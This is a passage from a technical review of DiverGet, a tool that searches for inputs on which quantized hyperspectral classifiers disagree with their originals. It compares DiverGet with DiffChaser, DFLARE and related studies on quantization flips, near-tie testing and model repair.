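DiverGet's average success rate is 3.6 times DiffChaser's with PSO and 2.4 times with GA, not four times as the paper's abstract states. Neither average describes the individual networks very well, because DiffChaser almost completely failed on HybridSN, while on SSRN PSO's success rate was about 2.8 times DiffChaser's.

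The timings, which come from only three of the 50 runs, are mixed. On SSRN, DiffChaser was about five times as fast as PSO, so the team is generous in calling the two "comparable". On HybridSN, DiffChaser was the slowest, but only because of the patches where it found no disagreement. Counting only patches with a disagreement, all three tools took about 5.4 seconds. Equal numbers of inputs also did not mean equal time. DiffChaser could have tried several times as many inputs in the 36 seconds that PSO needed for an SSRN patch.

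The team took care to compare DiverGet fairly with DiffChaser, which removes the most obvious objections. They ran DiverGet on single patches, as DiffChaser does, and gave it the divergence score, which uses the last layer's output much as DiffChaser's basic score does. DiffChaser normally stops at the first disagreement, so they switched this off and let it collect as many as it could. They also included the success rate, DiffChaser's own measure.

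The small budget is a bigger problem. In its own tests, *DiffChaser* used a population of 1,000 instead of 10. When Tian and colleagues ran it with its default settings, it needed about 3,640 inputs on average to find a disagreement, and at least 1,500 on average for every pair of models. The large population partly explains this, since two rounds of 1,000 candidates already use 2,000 inputs. DiffChaser might need fewer if it were tuned for a small budget, but there is no sign that anyone did this. In the same tests, its success rate was between 74% and almost 100% on small pictures of digits and everyday objects, but only 12% to 21% on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. It therefore had trouble with large inputs even before anyone tried it on hyperspectral patches.

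DiffChaser also had a narrower choice of distortions. Its paper describes only noise, although Tian and colleagues also list three kinds of blur among its operations. The paper doesn't state how much noise DiffChaser could add to each value, and this limit strongly affects how many disagreements it can find. Only DiverGet used the 20 dB filter, so the two tools' results didn't have to meet the same standard of similarity to the original patch.

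Random sampling with DiverGet's distortions had a higher divergence rate than DiffChaser on four of the eight pairs, three of them with HybridSN, even though the filter rejected more than 96% of the random inputs. On HybridSN and Pavia with QAT, the rates were 0.43% for random sampling and 0.002% for DiffChaser. Much of DiverGet's advantage on HybridSN therefore probably comes from its distortions rather than its search method, though this evidence is only suggestive because the patches and numbers of runs differed. On SSRN and Pavia with PTQ, DiffChaser did better, reaching 16.66% with noise alone, compared with 1.07% for random sampling. The paper has no experiment that gives both search methods the same distortions, which would separate the effect of the distortions from that of the search.

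The results show that DiverGet is the more useful of the two tools for these classifiers at this budget, but not that it is the best available search. DFLARE, which came out the year before DiverGet, used DiffChaser's operations and needed only about 25 inputs on average. It was tested on ordinary pictures without a realism filter, so the published results don't show whether DFLARE or DiverGet would do better on Pavia or Salinas.

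### How far two scenes can go

Disagreements were more common on Pavia than on Salinas. DiverGet attributes the difference to neighboring pixels, which still reveal the class of a damaged patch in Salinas's large uniform fields but help the classifier less among Pavia's small, scattered surfaces. This is plausible, but the scenes also differ in wavelengths and number of classes, and two scenes are too few to separate these causes.

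Haj Yahmed and colleagues attribute SSRN's greater number of disagreements to its having more layers, but two networks with different designs are too few to establish an effect of depth. With PSO, the two networks had almost the same average divergence rate, 14.7% for SSRN and 14.5% for HybridSN, but differed in how many patches were vulnerable.

The 8,000 patches also vary less than 8,000 separate images would, because they overlap and all the patches for a scene come from one image. A test patch can therefore share pixels with training patches. Images from a new flight over another city, in different light, would be a harder test of both models. The team argues that DiverGet's modular design makes it easy to adapt to other fields. That may be true of the software, but someone would still have to design and check a new set of distortions.

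All the quantized models came from one toolkit, and the experiments ran on cloud servers with two processor cores, not on a drone or a phone. The team did not include a control model converted to TensorFlow Lite without quantization. DiffChaser had already found disagreements after conversion alone, so the divergence rates may include some differences that 8-bit rounding did not cause.

The paper reports no human check of the distorted patches either. A specialist could have judged whether the land cover was still recognizable in a few hundred of the disagreements, and so estimated how many are too ambiguous to matter.

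Other researchers would find it hard to settle these questions by rerunning the experiments, because the paper gives no link to DiverGet's code. Polytechnique Montréal's catalog entry for the article by Haj Yahmed and colleagues, last changed in October 2026, lists no code or data. The scenes are public, the networks are open-source, and the team names the two Python libraries it adapted for PSO and GA. But anyone rebuilding the tool from the paper would have to guess how the search produced valid inputs about 70% of the time.

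## What measurements without DiverGet's search show

The simplest alternative to a search is to run the original and quantized models on a fixed set of inputs and count the disagreements. Other researchers can repeat the count, and every quantized model is tested on the same inputs, whereas DiverGet's search produces different inputs for each pair of models. Such counts support some of Haj Yahmed and colleagues' conclusions and conflict with others.

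### Disagreements on shifted data

DiverGet is based on the premise that a quantized model departs from its original more often when the inputs differ from the training data, which is called distribution shift. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested this without a search in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*. They trained two networks on each of four datasets, MNIST (digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs), iWildCam (wildlife camera pictures) and IMDb (film reviews). They then made 8-bit and 16-bit copies with TensorFlow Lite and CoreML, except for 8-bit TensorFlow Lite copies of the review networks, which TensorFlow Lite did not support. For the digits and photographs, they used public benchmarks that add fog, blur, noise and similar damage to the test images. The other shifts were natural, with wildlife pictures from different cameras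 and reviews from different websites. They count 42 shifted sets, but this total apparently includes the four original test sets.

Hu and colleagues report more disagreements under shift in 241 of 294 comparisons, or 82%. The counts printed in their paper give a lower share, 223 of 300, or 74%. Eight of those 300 could not have shown an increase, because they use an "identity" set that contains the original digits unaltered. For one small digit classifier, fog raised the number of disagreements from 14 to 542 out of 10,000 images. These results show, without DiverGet's search, that shift usually makes disagreements more common.

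The wildlife results are weaker evidence than they look because the study reports the number of disagreements instead of the rate. One network had 14,279 disagreements on the shifted set, more than the 8,154 images in the unshifted set. The shifted set must therefore be much larger, so a higher count there doesn't show a higher rate.

Most of the clear exceptions involve 8-bit TensorFlow Lite, the format that DiverGet's experiments used. On CIFAR-10, the two networks quantized this way had fewer disagreements on shifted images than on unshifted ones in 33 of 38 comparisons. One of them, NiN, disagreed with its quantized copy on 514 unshifted images but on 70 brightened ones, and there is no obvious reason why brightening would reduce disagreements. NiN's counts are also at most 164 for the first 15 distortions in alphabetical order and at least 604 for the last four, which looks more like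 a change in the set-up than an effect of the distortions. The unshifted counts may also be unusually high. The other network, a ResNet-20, had 456 disagreements on unshifted images, whereas Tian and colleagues counted 62 for a different 8-bit ResNet-20 on a test set of the same size.

The choice of toolkit also matters. CoreML's copies had fewer disagreements than TensorFlow Lite's in 13 of 14 comparisons, so DiverGet's rates may partly reflect TensorFlow Lite rather than 8-bit rounding in general.

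A fixed benchmark can show how often two models disagree under a particular kind of fog, which DiverGet can't measure because its search favors settings that make the models disagree. But these benchmarks apply only one kind of damage at a time, while a search can find combinations that nobody thought to include.

### Whether QAT increases disagreements

Haj Yahmed and colleagues concluded that QAT "can be less robust" than PTQ against natural distortions, even though QAT lets a network adapt to rounding during training and so should produce a more faithful copy. They suggest this is because QAT fits its ranges closely to the training data, which leaves the copy badly prepared for unfamiliar inputs. The table below shows their results, with PTQ before QAT in each cell. The first two columns of figures show the number of disagreements, and the last shows the median divergence rate.

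| Network and scene | Undistorted data | Random distortions | DiverGet's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSRN, Pavia | 136 / 1 | 1,609 / 763 | 24.05% / 15.68% |
| SSRN, Salinas | 0 / 40 | 132 / 498 | 5.05% / 18.27% |
| HybridSN, Pavia | 0 / 1 | 133 / 522 | 8.43% / 10.92% |
| HybridSN, Salinas | 0 / 10 | 110 / 506 | 3.07% / 9.96% |

QAT had the higher rate in three of the four pairs, but PTQ had the higher rate for SSRN on Pavia. This exception is not a sampling accident, since PTQ again had more disagreements for SSRN on Pavia in the separate 50-run comparison with DiffChaser, by 24.96% to 16.42% with PSO and 35.90% to 28.86% with GA. DiffChaser found 16.66% for PTQ and 0.31% for QAT. Averaged over the two networks, PTQ's rates on Pavia were slightly higher than QAT's with either fitness function, so QAT's worse overall result comes from Salinas.

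The undistorted data also weaken the proposed explanation, because if the QAT copies depart from the original on ordinary patches too, unfamiliar inputs can't be the whole reason. PTQ and QAT rank in the same order on these data as in the search for all four pairs, although for HybridSN on Pavia they differ by only one disagreement.

Hu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their experiments, QAT generally reduced disagreements, particularly for TensorFlow Lite on artificially distorted images. It also reduced the average change in accuracy or left it the same in 10 of 12 comparisons. One of the two exceptions is again 8-bit TensorFlow Lite on CIFAR-10, where the average change rose from 0.20 to 0.77 percentage points.

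Both studies could be right, because they compare the quantized model with different references. What follows is an inference, since neither study tests it. Call the original network *O*, the network after QAT but before the final conversion *T*, and the finished 8-bit copy *Q*. If *d* is the share of inputs on which two models choose different labels, then

$$d(O,Q) \le d(O,T) + d(T,Q)$$

DiverGet measures *d*(*O*, *Q*), which includes any changes that the extra training caused. Hu and colleagues measure only *d*(*T*, *Q*), because they compare each trained network with its own quantized copy.

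Suppose PTQ changes 1% of an original network's labels, while QAT's extra training changes 3% and the conversion that follows changes 0.5%. DiverGet's method compares the QAT copy with the original, so the two would disagree on between 2.5% and 3.5% of inputs and QAT would look worse than PTQ. Hu and colleagues' method compares the copy with the retrained network just before conversion, so the disagreement would be 0.5% and QAT would look better. Training the original for the same extra time without simulated rounding, then counting how many labels change, could separate the effect of extra training from that of quantization, but neither study includes this control.

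DiverGet's comparison is the relevant one for an engineer who has already checked the original network and wants a faithful copy, because users will notice a changed answer whether training or rounding caused it. But the comparison doesn't show that QAT makes a network more sensitive to rounding.

### Near-ties in ordinary data

Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, measured how many decisions change on ordinary, undistorted inputs. Rane converted four image classifiers and one sentence classifier with four current tools (ExecuTorch, LiteRT, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT), then compared each converted model with its source on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences not used in the conversion.

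Rane tested conversion without quantization, a control that DiverGet's experiments lack. All 34 strict 32-bit conversions reproduced every decision of the original networks, but DiffChaser's search had earlier found disagreements after conversion alone. The software has changed since then, but the two results are compatible even without that change, because inputs that cause disagreements can exist without appearing among thousands of ordinary images.

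At 8 bits, ten of the 14 image conversions failed Rane's accuracy test, which allowed a change of at most one percentage point. The worst changed 98% of one network's decisions, which any accuracy check would catch. The other four passed but still changed between 2.42% and 4.07% of decisions. In the ONNX Runtime copy of ResNet-50, accuracy fell by only 0.15 points while about 320 decisions changed. Of these, 114 were new errors, 102 were corrections, and about 100 replaced one wrong label with another.

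Most of the changed decisions were near-ties. For one photograph, ResNet-50 gave golden retriever a probability of 0.14 and cocker spaniel 0.12, and the LiteRT copy reversed the order. For DeiT, another of the image classifiers, 84% of the decisions that LiteRT changed were among the 10% of images with the smallest gap between the top two probabilities. This fits the rounding argument that disagreements should cluster where the original was close to a tie. The pattern did not hold for the conversions that ruined accuracy, which also changed many confident decisions.

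Hu and colleagues likewise found that this gap predicted disagreements better than three other measures of uncertainty in 27 of 30 cases. But they also found 238 disagreements where the gap was above 0.95, all with 8-bit TensorFlow Lite, and a test limited to near-ties would miss these.

PTQ adds another source of variation because it sets its ranges from a sample of data. Rane built each 8-bit copy twice, using two separate samples of 256 inputs. The two ONNX Runtime copies of ResNet-50 disagreed with each other on 3.44% of images, almost as often as the first disagreed with the original. DiverGet's comparison of PTQ and QAT used only one PTQ copy of each network, and its 50 runs varied the patches and the search but not the copy. So despite the small p-values, a different sample might have changed the order, at least for the closest pair, HybridSN on Pavia.

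Rane also used the near-ties to build a test that needs only 200 inputs. Before converting anything, Rane picked the 200 of 2,000 training inputs with the smallest gap in the original model. The test flagged any converted model that changed even one of those 200 decisions. It caught all 40 image conversions and all six text conversions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions on the full evaluation data, and it raised no false alarms on the exact 32-bit conversions. A random set of 200 inputs caught 38 of the 40 image conversions, but only four of the six text conversions. The near-ties were also better than the random set at ranking conversions by how much they changed.

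This check is probably enough for an engineer who wants to know whether a conversion changed any decisions, or which of several conversions changed the fewest. It needs no labels or list of distortions, and it uses fewer inputs than the 250 DiverGet generated for a single patch. It can't be used to estimate how often decisions change in ordinary use, because it picks the inputs whose decisions are most likely to change. For ResNet-50, LiteRT changed the decisions on 51 of the 200 near-ties (25.5%) but on only 2.42% of the evaluation images.

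The set of near-ties also cannot replace a test of damaged inputs. It would leave out a meadow patch that the original model classifies with confidence, even though a failed detector might turn that patch into a near-tie. The hyperspectral classifiers are so accurate that their ordinary data may contain few near-ties. For the three DiverGet pairs without disagreements on undistorted data, testing the 200 closest patches might flag nothing.

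A tester could combine the two methods by distorting patches at random, discarding the invalid ones, running only the original model on the rest, and keeping the 200 closest to a tie. The same set would then work for every quantized copy. None of these studies includes this combination, but it would take much less computation than a new search for each pair, and the results would be easier to compare.

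### Changed answers in language models

Researchers who compress language models have run into the same problem with accuracy. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six quantization schemes on chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Accuracy on seven sets of questions moved by no more than about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one scheme, GPTQ with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, changed very few answers. They call these changes flips and believe they were the first to identify them in compressed models. That claim seems too strong, since Hu and colleagues had already reported disagreements at equal accuracy in image and text classifiers.

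Flips also don't cover every disagreement, because they exclude changes from one wrong answer to another. Counting those changes would raise the totals on multiple-choice questions by roughly 20% to 40%.

The gains and losses balance well, even though any change to a right answer makes it wrong and only a change to the correct option makes a wrong answer right. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to near-ties between options. The models were less sure of their wrong answers, so those changed more often. In one 4-bit copy of the largest Llama 2 model, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed but only 5.0% of the right ones. Enough of the changed wrong answers became correct to make up for most of the losses.

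Quantization can also change a newer model's answers while barely changing its accuracy. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) simulated quantization of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and tested it on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 8-bit copy answered 5.0% of the questions differently from the original, while accuracy fell from 49.6% to 49.5%. A 6-bit copy scored 49.8% but differed from the 8-bit copy on 15.8% of the questions.

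They also tested whether a disagreement between two copies predicts a wrong answer. It did, but only about as well as the 8-bit copy's own uncertainty, which requires no extra computation. If this also holds for image classifiers, disagreements mostly occur on inputs whose answers were already uncertain, and the original's probabilities could have identified those inputs.

### Repairing a model with its disagreements

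Haj Yahmed and colleagues suggest that developers could use difference-inducing inputs to repair a quantized model, which might be quicker than retraining it from scratch. They did not try this themselves. They cite work by Hu and colleagues as an example, but it is not very encouraging.

Hu and colleagues added the disagreements from each test set to the training data, trained the original network for 5 or 10 more passes through the data, and quantized it again. For ResNet-50 on the wildlife pictures, this removed 445 of 469 disagreements but created 438 new ones. A plausible reason is that retraining moves the boundaries between classes, so different inputs become near-ties.

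Their conclusion that retraining fails to reduce the total number of disagreements is slightly too negative. The total fell for seven of the eight networks, including a 26% drop for NiN, from 540 to 401. However, they counted disagreements on the same test sets that supplied the new training examples, so the reduction on unseen inputs would probably be smaller.

Tian and colleagues, who developed DFLARE, added a very small network after the compressed model without changing the model itself. They trained this network, DREPAIR, to predict the original model's label from the compressed model's output probabilities, using equal numbers of ordinary images and images on which DFLARE had found disagreements. On other images from the same collection, DREPAIR reduced disagreements by up to 48.48%. That result was for a network compressed by pruning, which removes weights instead of rounding them.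 The largest reduction for a quantized network was 38.68%.

On average across all 21 models, DREPAIR corrected 32.73% of the disagreements but caused new ones on 4.17% of the inputs where the models had agreed. Half of the test inputs were disagreements, which makes this exchange look better than it would be in ordinary use. If disagreements make up a share *p* of all inputs, the repair helps only when

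$$0.3273\,p > 0.0417\,(1-p)$$

which requires *p* to be above about 11%. Suppose instead that the models disagree on 300 out of 10,000 inputs. At the average rates, DREPAIR would correct about 98 of these and create about 404 others, which doubles the total. These averages hide large differences between models. For the digit classifiers, DREPAIR caused almost no new disagreements, so it could help even when disagreements are rare. For the quantized models that classify photographs, it mostly caused new ones on 4% to 8% of the inputs that had agreed.

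Tian and colleagues also reran DFLARE on six of the repaired models. It still found a disagreement near every starting image, though it needed about 1.5 to 4.5 times as many attempts as before the repair.

A more recent method, presented in *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), changes the quantization itself in models that answer questions about images. The quantized model writes an answer, and the method compares its top-ranked next word with the original's at each step. Where the two differ or nearly differ, the method adjusts the quantization settings to restore the original's rankings, giving priority to steps where the choice would lead to a very different continuation. A separate term in the loss keeps the model's behavior on ordinary inputs close to the original's. After each adjustment, the method collects new answers, because the quantized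 model now makes different mistakes.

Fan and colleagues counted flips in three settings, and in each their method produced fewer than the other quantization methods they compared. Accuracy on MMMU, a set of difficult questions about images, was 48.8% with the full method and 47.1% when it used only outright disagreements. Without the term for ordinary inputs, accuracy fell to 44.3%. Language models differ from patch classifiers in many ways, but this result and the side effects of DREPAIR both suggest that a good repair needs more than a collection of disagreements. DiverGet stores only the distortions that make the models disagree, so a developer trying a similar method would also have to save the near misses and include ordinary patches.
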